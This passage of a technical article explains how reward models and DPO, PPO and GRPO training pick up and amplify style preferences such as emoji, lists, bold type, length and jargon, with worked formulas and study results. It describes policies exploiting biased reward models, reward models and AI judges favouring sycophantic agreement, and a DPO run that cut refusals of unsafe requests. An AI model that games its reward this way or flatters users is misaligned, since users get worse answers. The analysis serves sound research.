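Annotators within a dataset disagree too. For Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimated a separate coefficient for each annotator's preference for paragraphs over lists. The coefficients have a mean of −0.37, so the typical annotator prefers lists, but their standard deviation is 0.42. By the study's estimate, 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Annotators disagreed more about this than about any other feature in the dataset.

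Even the preference for length is weaker in some datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that chosen responses in HH-RLHF are on average only 16 characters, or about three words, longer than rejected ones. In Arena's data, the difference is 32 words. Length still helped a reward model tell chosen from rejected responses in HH-RLHF. Adding it as an input raised the model's ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, from 0.74 to 0.77. Adding a toxicity score instead raised it to 0.80, so harmful language was a better predictor than length in this dataset.

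Datasets disagree partly because their voters were choosing between different kinds of responses. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can only measure a preference for something that varies within its pairs. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and varied a lot in style and tone. Community Alignment's came from one model instructed to express diverse values, so they varied more in subject matter. Emoji were rare in all the human data that Findeis and colleagues examined, which leaves little evidence about what people think of a chatbot that uses them constantly.

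### Is a liked style an error?

It is reasonable to choose a list because it is easier to follow. One annotator in Community Alignment, comparing plans for a bike tour, explained that the list format "helps me better read and understand the route planned", so the formatting was part of what made the answer useful. Findeis and colleagues start from a similar position, that tone and style matter to users in addition to correctness and that standard benchmarks miss them. Someone who asks for a roast and gets a polite refusal has a legitimate complaint about tone. If developers removed every effect of style from the votes, they would lose this information.

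Scale AI treats style as a confounder, meaning that it affects users' votes and can be mistaken for the core capabilities that the leaderboard is supposed to compare. Using more headings, for example, doesn't make a model more capable. The clearest case is loading time. Users preferred responses that took longer to load, but this doesn't mean that chatbots should be slower. Scale AI guesses that people associate a delay with more careful thought.

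Votes can mislead about content in the same way. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that annotators were rejecting answers that gave irrelevant sustainability advice, for example in response to a question about how to build a website. A reward model could instead learn to penalise sustainability advice in general, even in answers to questions about sustainability.

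These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different uses of the same votes. Someone who wants to know which model reasons best should remove the effect of lists, while someone designing a chat product may want to keep it. Both would benefit from knowing why voters preferred the style, but the regressions can't fully show this. Chen and colleagues and Scale AI both warn that their regressions may have left out other factors.

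Zhang and colleagues argue that even a genuine preference for a format can cause problems in online training. Changing the format is much easier than improving the content, so the policy will tend to change the format first and keep doing so as long as the score rises.

Suppose readers like a single emoji, and choose a response that has one over an otherwise identical response without it 55% of the time. That corresponds to a weight of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. If the reward model adds 0.20 for every emoji, it predicts that a response with ten emoji will beat the plain one with probability σ(2.0), or 88%. Its predictions are right for all the pairs that people voted on, because no response in those pairs had more than one emoji. They are wrong only for responses with more emoji, which training then encourages. A reward that stopped rising after the first emoji would match the same preference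 without encouraging the model to add more.

Limiting the amount of formatting doesn't help people whose taste differs from the majority's. If 18% of users prefer paragraphs and the reward model scores lists higher for everyone, a policy that maximises the score will give those users lists too. Movva and colleagues gave each annotator an individual weight for this one feature, learned from up to 16 of that person's conversations, which slightly improved predictions of that person's other votes. They consider formatting fairly safe to personalise, unlike political opinions, where giving people what they already like could create an echo chamber.

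## How does a reward model learn to score style?

A reward model learns from the differences between two responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the training as logistic regression on differences in reward. It adds that the choice of rejected responses determines which distinctions the model can learn. For a simple reward model, we can calculate exactly how each pair changes the score for emoji.

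### The update from one pair

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f measures one feature of the response, for example 1 if it has emoji and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the weight of that feature. Let P be the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the labelled choice, σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Training reduces the loss, −ln P. The slope of −ln σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), and changing one weight changes the score gap z in proportion to the difference in that feature. One training step therefore changes each weight by

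change in w = η × (1 − P) × (f_chosen − f_rejected)

where η, the learning rate, is a small constant that sets the size of the steps.

The factor 1 − P is how far the prediction fell short of the label, and it is the same for every feature in the pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes its effect as a built-in focus on hard examples, because pairs that the model already ranks confidently hardly change its weights. The last factor determines which weights change. If both responses have emoji, or neither does, this factor is zero for emoji and the emoji weight does not change.

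Of the two egg answers, only the chosen one has emoji, and only the chosen one speaks as a character. If all weights start at zero, P is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights for emoji and for speaking as a character each rise by 0.05. The update doesn't depend on which feature swayed the reader. If the two features always occurred together in chosen answers and never in rejected ones, their weights would stay equal. Emoji would then account for half of the bonus even if readers cared only about the character.

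Content affects the size of each update through P. If the model already scores the chosen response 2.2 points higher for its content, P is 0.9 and the emoji weight moves only a fifth as far as it would if the two scores were equal. Style weights therefore grow most on pairs whose content the model can't yet judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives mathematics as an example. Checking an answer takes reasoning, so a Bradley-Terry reward model tends to rely on how detailed the solution is. It may also raise the weight of a polite tone for all prompts, even those where politeness is irrelevant.

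The same rule explains why the emoji weight settled at 0.85 when the emoji response won 700 of 1,000 pairs. At that weight, each of the 700 wins raises it by 0.3η and each of the 300 losses lowers it by 0.7η, so the changes cancel out. If the emoji response wins every time, the weight keeps rising, in steps that shrink as P approaches 1.

Real reward models are neural networks, but most compute the final score in a similar way. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, developers typically replace a language model's last layer with one that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. The formula is exact for that layer, with the internal activity as the features. Training usually changes the earlier layers too, so a pair without emoji can still affect how the model scores emoji. For example, if the network represents emoji and exclamation marks similarly, pairs that differ in exclamation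 marks could shift the score for both.

### What the three layouts teach

| Where the emoji are | Difference in the feature | Effect on the emoji weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only in chosen | +1 | Rises by η(1 − P) |
| Only in rejected | −1 | Falls by η(1 − P) |
| In both, or in neither | 0 | No direct effect |

A reward model trained on Çalık and Akkus's friendly and formal answers would therefore learn to favour casual language. One trained on humanizer-dpo, where decorative emoji appear in the rejected answers, would learn to penalise emoji. In the linear model, the penalty applies to every prompt, including a request for a birthday message with lots of emoji. A network can learn to limit the penalty to some prompts, but only if the training data include prompts for which emoji are appropriate.

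Pairs in which both responses have emoji don't teach a reward model to ignore emoji. Suppose every pair in a dataset has three emoji in each response. Adding five points to the score of every response with emoji, or subtracting five, wouldn't change the loss, because both scores in each pair would change equally. The labels therefore don't determine how the model will score a response with emoji against a plain one. That depends on the network's starting point and on how it generalises from other features.

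The reward model's comparisons between two plain responses are also uncertain, because it learned to compare emoji-filled responses and its training data contained no plain ones. A linear model would apply what it learned unchanged to plain responses, but a neural network might not. This matters once a policy starts writing its own responses, since some may be plain and the reward model will still score them.

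Two responses that both contain emoji can still differ in how many they have. In the sample question from DPO-zh-en-emoji, the Chinese answer has 19 emoji and the English one has 17. If the feature is the number of emoji and the Chinese answer is chosen, the difference is +2, so the pair pushes the weight up twice as hard as a pair with one emoji against none. A weight learned from such small differences also applies to much larger ones, such as the earlier example of ten emoji against none.

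Moya and colleagues tested a difference in emoji count directly, using pairs in which the safe response is always the chosen one. They inserted different numbers of copies of one emoji into the two responses. The safe response usually got more emoji in the training pairs and fewer in the test pairs. They trained a small Llama model with DPO, which fits the same formula. Even after they added 500 randomly selected corrective pairs, the model preferred the safe response in only 59.3% of the test pairs.

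### When each side has its own author

Most datasets mix the three layouts, because a language model uses emoji in some answers and not in others. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out what happens when one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Developers sometimes do this to avoid paying for a judge, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is the better one. If the two models write independently, the share of labels that someone could guess from a single style feature is

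accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p_chosen − p_rejected|

where each p is the share of that model's responses that have the feature. Pairs in which both responses have it, or neither does, count as coin tosses.

For example, if the chosen model uses emoji in 60% of its answers and the rejected model in 10%, emoji alone predict the label 75% of the time. The emoji weight depends only on pairs in which exactly one response has emoji. Emoji appear only in the chosen response in 54% of all pairs and only in the rejected response in 4%, so the response with emoji is the chosen one in 93% of the pairs that affect the weight. A reward model with no other features would give emoji a weight of ln(54/4) = 2.6, three times the weight from the earlier example.

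An average over the whole dataset can hide such a pattern. Suppose the chosen model uses emoji in 50% of its chat answers and 10% of its mathematics answers, while the rejected model uses them in 10% of its chat answers and 50% of its mathematics answers. If the prompts are split evenly between the two subjects, both models use emoji 30% of the time overall, and emoji appear not to predict the label. But within each subject, they predict it 70% of the time. A reward model takes both the prompt and the response as input, so it can learn to score emoji higher in chat and lower in mathematics.

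Using responses from more models weakens the pattern, because the model that uses the most emoji isn't always on the chosen side. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't help if better models also tend to use the style more. They trained a small model, OLMo2-1B, with DPO. Its average score across four benchmarks rose 4.8 points with a dataset written by many models and ranked by an AI judge, but fell 0.1 points with data written by fixed pairs of models. The datasets also differ in how they were labelled, but adding more models without a judge still recovered part of the gap for most of the models tested.

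### Injecting a preference with a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how little one-sided data it takes to create a preference for formatting. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback in which GPT-4's scores for the two responses differed by more than one point, and deleted every pair that contained the format they were studying. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected response was the same text without it. Finally, they trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on the mixture and tested it on 200 counterfactual pairs. The table shows how often it preferred the formatted version:

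| Pairs added | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists | 83% | 80% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, 0.70% is about 500 pairs and 0.14% is about 100. The counts may be lower, because deleting every pair with bold type or lists in a later experiment removed 57% of the data, and 0.70% of the remainder would be about 215 pairs.

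The filtering helps explain why so few pairs had such a large effect. It removed every pair in which a formatted response lost to an unformatted one, so every added pair pushed the weight on formatting up. In the standard version of UltraFeedback, by contrast, bold type appears in about 1,960 preferred responses and 1,590 unpreferred ones. If no pair has bold type on both sides, a reward model whose only feature was bold type would give it a weight of 0.21. Adding 500 pairs in which the bold response always wins would raise the weight to 0.44. With those 500 pairs alone, the weight would have no upper limit.

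The conditions also favoured the injection because Zhang and colleagues made the added pairs and the test pairs by the same process. The reward model was therefore tested on exactly the kind of difference it had just learned.

They also argue that deleting the formatted pairs did not fully remove the preference for bold type, since the model trained only on the filtered data still chose it 57.5% of the time. This evidence is weak because, with 200 pairs, a model with no preference would choose bold type between about 43% and 57% of the time in most tests. If the preference is real, it could come from the underlying Llama model, which uses a lot of bold type in its own answers.

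### How a slight majority becomes a consistent choice

A reward model can strongly prefer bold type and lists in this test even without injection. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on the unfiltered data, it chose responses with bold type 89% of the time and responses with lists 92.5% of the time. But bold responses had won only about 55% of the ordinary pairs that differed in their use of bold.

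This is partly because even a small bonus decides every comparison in which nothing else differs. A reward model with a weight of 0.21 for bold type correctly predicts that 55% of voters will prefer the bold version, but it would still choose bold in every pair that differs only in bold type.

The size of the bonus matters when content is at stake. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's preference data and tested it on RM-Bench. This benchmark contains correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Its three levels of difficulty match the three layouts:

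| Which answer has the richer style | How often the correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|
| The correct one | 87.6% |
| Neither | 70.6% |
| The incorrect one | 42.4% |

When the incorrect answer was longer or more formatted, the reward model picked the correct one less than half the time. The log-odds of picking the correct answer are 0.88 when the styles match. A richer style adds about 1.1 when the correct answer has it and subtracts about 1.2 when the incorrect answer does, so style had slightly more influence than correctness on this benchmark. Wang and colleagues trace such preferences to a mild imbalance in the data, citing earlier research in which the longer response was chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open datasets.

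### Comparing reward models with people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked whether people share the preferences that reward models learn. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, but not emoji.

To make counterfactual pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that changes caused by the rewriting itself would affect both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data, and three AI judges.

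Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The disagreement was only about 15% for structure, because people liked lists too, but over 50% for jargon and vagueness, which the reward models favoured much more than people did. The AI judges chose the more sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 of the training pairs to find where these preferences came from. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They conclude that reward models turn slight imbalances into exaggerated preferences.

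There is limited evidence that the models exaggerated the preference for structure. They chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but a model that had learned the 65.5% rate exactly would choose it in every counterfactual pair. The result for jargon is harder to explain this way. Jargon correlated less with human choices in the counterfactual pairs than in the training data, but the reward models still preferred it. People may have chosen responses with jargon in the training data because those responses showed more expertise, and had less reason to choose them when only the jargon differed.

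Vagueness fits the explanation less well. Its correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the counterfactual pairs, so the training labels don't seem to have rewarded it directly. The vague responses in this test make many general claims instead of a few specific ones. The reward models might have scored the number of claims as if it were thoroughness, but the study didn't test this.

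### Preferences for a familiar model's phrasing

Some styles are harder to define than a list or a technical term. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined whether reward models favour text that sounds like a particular language model. They took 4,800 responses by 24 models to users' prompts. For each of ten language models, they calculated the probability that model assigned to each response and compared it with the median for the other models. A high value means the response sounds more like that model than the rest. They checked whether these values rose or fell with the scores from five reward models.

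The average absolute correlation was weak, at 0.08 to 0.12, but every reward model had positive or negative correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some of the language models. The researchers estimate that a single language model's phrasing can account for 4–16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses, which they consider a contamination of the reward. However, they didn't control for response quality, so some of the correlation could arise because certain models' phrasing is more common in good answers.

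Fein and colleagues tested several other features under tighter control. To test length, they used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, a correct answer of about 480 words, and an incorrect answer of about 180 words. An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at picking the short correct answer over the incorrect one, but it usually picked the long correct answer. Several newer reward models picked the correct answer less often when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected. Under the update rule, too many training pairs in which the long response was rejected would have this effect.

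Hedging also lowered scores. When the correct answer started with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also scored a confident wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. On questions they otherwise got right, they favoured a user's incorrect suggestion in 24–63% of cases. All five also favoured some positions in a list of options, although position has nothing to do with quality.

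### How much the opening gives away

A reward model might not need to read far to recognise a style. In Çalık and Akkus's data, "Good day" at the start is enough to identify some of the rejected answers. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, measured how much of the information about the label comes early. They cut every response in three datasets to the same share of its length, trained a reward model on the shortened pairs, and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known labels:

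| Share of each response kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% |

Discarding half of every response barely changed accuracy on two of the datasets and improved it on the third. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, average accuracy was 70.5% using only the first tenth of each response, compared with 88% using full responses. A typical response in that dataset has fewer than 200 words, so a tenth is fewer than 20.

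This doesn't prove that the early information is about style. In the paper's example, a question about whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, both responses give their answer in the first sentence, so the early information could be the answer itself. Cutting both responses by the same percentage also leaves the longer one longer, so the reward model can still use length. Overall scores stayed steady, but some category scores changed a lot. When the reward model was trained on the first 40% of each Skywork response, accuracy on chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4% while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. Still, the results show that a reward model can reach its usual benchmark score without seeing how the training responses end.

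### Memorising the exceptions

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) separated the general rules that reward models learn from what they remember about particular pairs. They trained the same small Llama-based reward model 25 times on different subsets of the data, so that each pair was included in 20 runs and left out of five. If the model predicts the user's choice well only when it has trained on that pair, it has memorised the pair. The researchers then looked for features that explain which pairs are memorised, using PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the datasets of human votes that Movva and colleagues had analysed.

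In PRISM, 21 models wrote the responses. Apart from how strongly the user preferred a response, the strongest predictor was which models had written the pair. The reward models favoured some models' responses over others', broadly in line with users' preferences. They memorised the cases where a usually less popular model won, and did much worse on unseen cases of this kind. They also did worse when the same model had written both responses, so its general style couldn't help distinguish them.

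All the responses in Community Alignment came from one model, so the reward models couldn't use this shortcut. Instead, they memorised the choices of people with less formal education. Almost all of this group had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the group's English or in the topics it discussed. They therefore think the models had picked up on how the dataset was collected.

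These are statistical associations, and leaving each pair out only five times makes the estimates noisy. But the results for length fit the update rule. The reward models generally favoured longer and more complex responses. When a user chose a short response, sometimes a single word, the models tended to rank the pair correctly only after training on it. Such a pair has a low P, so it produces a large update. In a linear model, the update would have to lower the weight for length. A network can instead memorise the exception, which reduces the loss on that pair but leaves the preference for length in place for new responses. Pairs that contradict a style preference may therefore weaken that preference less in a real reward model than in a linear one.

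## How does preference optimisation amplify a rewarded style?

Once a reward model gives points for a style, training turns those points into a habit. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point for DPO:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, r is its score, and π₀ and π\* are the probabilities that the starting model and the best policy give to that response. ∝ means "proportional to", and the results still need to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

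Suppose the starting model uses emoji in 10% of its answers, the reward model adds 0.2 points for emoji, and the answers score the same otherwise. If β is 0.1, each emoji answer becomes e^(0.2/0.1) = e² = 7.4 times as likely relative to a plain one. The odds of emoji rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, which is a rate of 45%. The table shows the same calculation for other bonuses and for a stronger penalty:

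| Bonus for emoji | Readers who prefer the emoji version | Emoji rate at β = 1 | Emoji rate at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 15% | 94% |
| 0.85 | 70% | 21% | 99.8% |

A policy that initially used emoji in half its answers would use them in 55% at β = 1, which matches the share of readers who prefer them, and in 88% at β = 0.1. So a low β can turn a slight preference into heavy use, even if the reward model has measured the preference correctly.

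Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which response scores higher, but it has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

When an answer has several rewarded style features, their effects on its relative probability multiply. Bhalla and colleagues split the exponent into one term per concept, assuming that the concepts are independent. If emoji and a cheerful tone each add 0.2 points to the reward, the odds of an answer with both against an answer with neither rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

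How common a style becomes also depends on how common it was at the start. A style that appears in one answer in 10,000 would still appear in fewer than one in 1,000 after a 7.4-fold increase. Bhalla and colleagues therefore introduced new traits during SFT as well as DPO. For 5% of the SFT prompts, they rewrote the responses to show a trait, such as cheerfulness or overconfidence. For 5% of the DPO prompts, they made new pairs in which only the chosen response showed the trait. This was enough to instil each trait in Llama 3.1 8B.

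### When a few high scores decide the outcome

Emoji answers and plain answers usually differ in other ways that affect their scores. A result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) accounts for these differences. The paper studies agreement with users' false beliefs, but its mathematics applies to any feature that a response either has or lacks. The result implies that training multiplies the odds of the feature by the average of exp(r/β) among responses that have it, divided by the same average among those that don't.

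An exponential average gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose every plain answer scores 0, while 99% of emoji answers score −0.1 and the other 1% score 1, so emoji answers score lower on average. At β = 1, the ratio of the emoji answers' exponential average to that of the plain answers is 0.92, and training makes emoji slightly rarer. At β = 0.1, the few high-scoring answers raise the ratio to about 220, and emoji answers become much more common relative to plain ones. A developer who compared only the average scores would wrongly predict that emoji become rarer at β = 0.1 too.

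When training changes the policy only slightly, however, the average scores do predict the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues tested this with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

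The researchers then used best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less likely to agree on the others. Developers could run the same check for emoji before training a policy.

### The DPO loss and its implicit reward

DPO has no separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward:

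r(x,y) = β ln(π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is the scaling constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one response's score from the other's. Replacing π\* with π, the policy in training, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

Each of the two terms inside σ is the score that DPO gives to a response, known as its implicit reward. To reduce the loss, each step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

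β × (1 − P) × [∇ ln π(chosen) − ∇ ln π(rejected)]

where ∇ ln π is the direction that raises a response's log-probability fastest, and P is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the label. The factor 1 − P plays the same role as in the reward model's update.

DPO trains no separate reward model, but it still amplifies a preferred style. If emoji answers win 55% of otherwise equal comparisons, a policy that fits these labels exactly has an implicit reward bonus of 0.2 for emoji. At β = 0.1, this again multiplies the odds of an emoji answer by 7.4.

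When one style is chosen in every pair, as casual language is in Çalık and Akkus's data, the implicit bonus for that style has no upper limit, whatever the value of β.

### When both responses have emoji

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If both responses open with the same greeting and emoji, the terms for those tokens are identical in the two halves of the DPO update and cancel. Later emoji follow different text in each response, so their terms cancel only partly. Pairs with emoji on both sides therefore have little direct effect on how often the model uses emoji.

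But the rest of the update can change the probability of both responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) stresses that the loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards. That gap can widen while both probabilities fall. Suppose the policy initially gives each response a probability of 1%. If the chosen response falls to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.05%, the loss decreases even though the chosen response is now half as likely, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared.

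In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen responses. Such falls are common in practice. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) followed ten randomly selected chosen responses while a Llama 3 8B model trained on summaries of Reddit posts, and all ten became less likely with every pass through the data.

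Razin and colleagues produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. They call displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In a larger test, they trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of responses to unsafe requests so that it would refuse them, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

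Razin and colleagues trace displacement to pairs whose two responses produce similar internal activity in the model. *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes much of this similarity to how developers generate current preference datasets. Pairs in which both responses use emoji or play the same character might be especially prone to displacement, but a shared style isn't enough to show this, because measures based on shared tokens didn't identify the harmful pairs in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

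If displacement occurs, the labels don't determine whether the lost probability goes to other emoji answers or to plain ones. The model's existing tendencies may matter more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, who found that DPO concentrates probability on whichever token was already most likely at each position. A model that tends to put an emoji after a greeting could therefore do so more often, even if no pair rewarded it.

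When a good response loses probability, the harm is probably greater for mathematics than for style. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO often lowers performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. If a correct solution loses probability, few other correct responses can gain it, whereas a friendly greeting has many acceptable alternatives.

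A common remedy is to add an SFT term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* studies a loss with such a term and reports that the implicit reward of chosen responses stayed between −0.072 and 0.052, while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2. But the SFT term rewards every token of the chosen response, whatever the rejected one contains, so emoji that appear in both no longer cancel out. For the refusal problem, Razin and colleagues got better results by removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar.

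### Training against a biased reward model

Zhang and colleagues gave reward models a preference for bold type or lists by adding a few hundred one-sided pairs to the training data, then trained policies with those models. They didn't run this experiment for emoji.

The experiment began with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already used bold type and lists often. The model wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model scored them, and DPO trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. Bold type and lists became more common with all four reward models tested, including the one trained only on data without these formats. Bold type increased more when the reward model had extra training to favour it.

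Best-of-n sampling with the same starting model had a milder effect. With the reward model that favoured both formats, the share of answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before, a limit that the exponential formula lacks.

For a comparison with online training, Zhang and colleagues switched to a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through SFT only and rarely used bold type. They tested three methods:

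- Offline DPO labelled responses to all 60,000 prompts in one batch.
- Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and the latest policy wrote new responses for each round.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm, scored the policy's responses throughout training.

The win rate in the table is the length-adjusted share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The last column is accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

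| Model | Bold | Lists | Win rate | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 30.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 31.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 30.7% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 30.6% |

The odds of bold type rose about 12-fold with offline DPO and 99-fold with iterative DPO. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the iterative model used the formats about as much as the offline model did after 60,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, beyond some point, more offline data adds no further bias, while online methods continue to exploit the reward model in new ways.

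The methods also differed in how far they let the policy move. Zhang and colleagues reset the starting model π₀ after every round of iterative DPO, so each round's penalty covered only that round's change. If each round reaches the best policy, three rounds multiply the odds by exp(3r/β), compared with exp(r/β) for one round. In the emoji example, three rounds would raise the rate from 10% to 98%, while one round would raise it to 45%. PPO started with a β of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Some of the gap between online and offline training may therefore come from a looser penalty, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of training online.

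The win rate tripled under iterative DPO, while accuracy on MATH hardly changed. The answers may have improved in ways that competition problems don't measure. But GPT-4's judgements also favour bold type and lists, so some of the increase may reflect formatting.

### Why format changes before content

The formula gives one reason why formatting is easier to change than content. A policy that always produces a certain kind of response incurs a KL penalty of at least β ln(1/p), where p is how often the starting model produces it. At β = 0.1, the minimum penalty is 0.23 points for always using a format that started at 10%, and 0.69 points for always giving a correct solution that started at one in 1,000. The reward model must also recognise the solution as correct.

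The policy must also produce a behaviour before training can reward it. The starting model in the online experiments used lists in 27% of its answers. At that rate, five samples would include responses both with and without a list for about 79% of prompts. If the model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, only about 5% of sets of five contain a correct solution. In the other 95%, all the solutions are wrong, and one may score highest on format alone.

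A formatting habit also carries over easily from one prompt to another. Bold headings can raise the score of both a recipe and a legal summary, whereas a correct fact about boiling eggs doesn't help with the legal summary. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so a style can also spread beyond the persona it was meant for.

Some algorithms amplify small style bonuses. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) generates a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight responses are equally good, but four have emoji and score a thousandth of a point higher. After the division, the emoji responses score +1 and the plain ones score −1, as they would if the bonus had been a full point. A bonus too small to outweigh any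 real difference in quality can therefore determine which responses training favours when their quality is equal.

### Length, the oldest case

Developers noticed that answers were getting longer well before they studied emoji or bold type. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an early experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that training with human feedback had made over supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

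Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found similar growth in length without a separate reward model. Chosen responses were on average only 5% longer than rejected ones in HH-RLHF and 8% longer in a dataset of Reddit summaries. Yet models trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made the answers even longer.

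The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training pairs, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers that the trained policy wrote. A developer who checked only the training pairs would have missed the problem. Similarly, pairs with at most one emoji can't show how a reward model will score a response with ten.

Park and colleagues added a length term to the DPO loss:

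loss = −ln σ(gap in implicit reward + α × (chosen length − rejected length))

When the chosen response is longer, the added term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair. With α = 0.01 and a chosen response 100 tokens longer, the term adds 1. If the implicit rewards are equal, this lowers the factor 1 − P from 0.50 to 0.27, whereas a chosen response 100 tokens shorter raises it to 0.73.

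This kept answers much closer to their original length. Among models with the same average answer length, those trained with the new loss had win rates up to 15–20% better, as judged by GPT-4. Standard DPO reached its best win rate on HH-RLHF within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The model with the length term improved more slowly but finished ahead. Park and colleagues think standard DPO quickly learned the length that GPT-4 scored highly, then failed to learn subtler qualities. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another variant, which shortened answers by 10–40%.

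In online training, a simple way to correct for length is to subtract a penalty for each token from the score. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that this lowered performance at every penalty strength they tried, because a policy can raise its score by writing less even if its answers get worse. They instead divide the score by a number that grows with the answer's length relative to others in its group, so an answer that scores zero gains nothing by being shorter.

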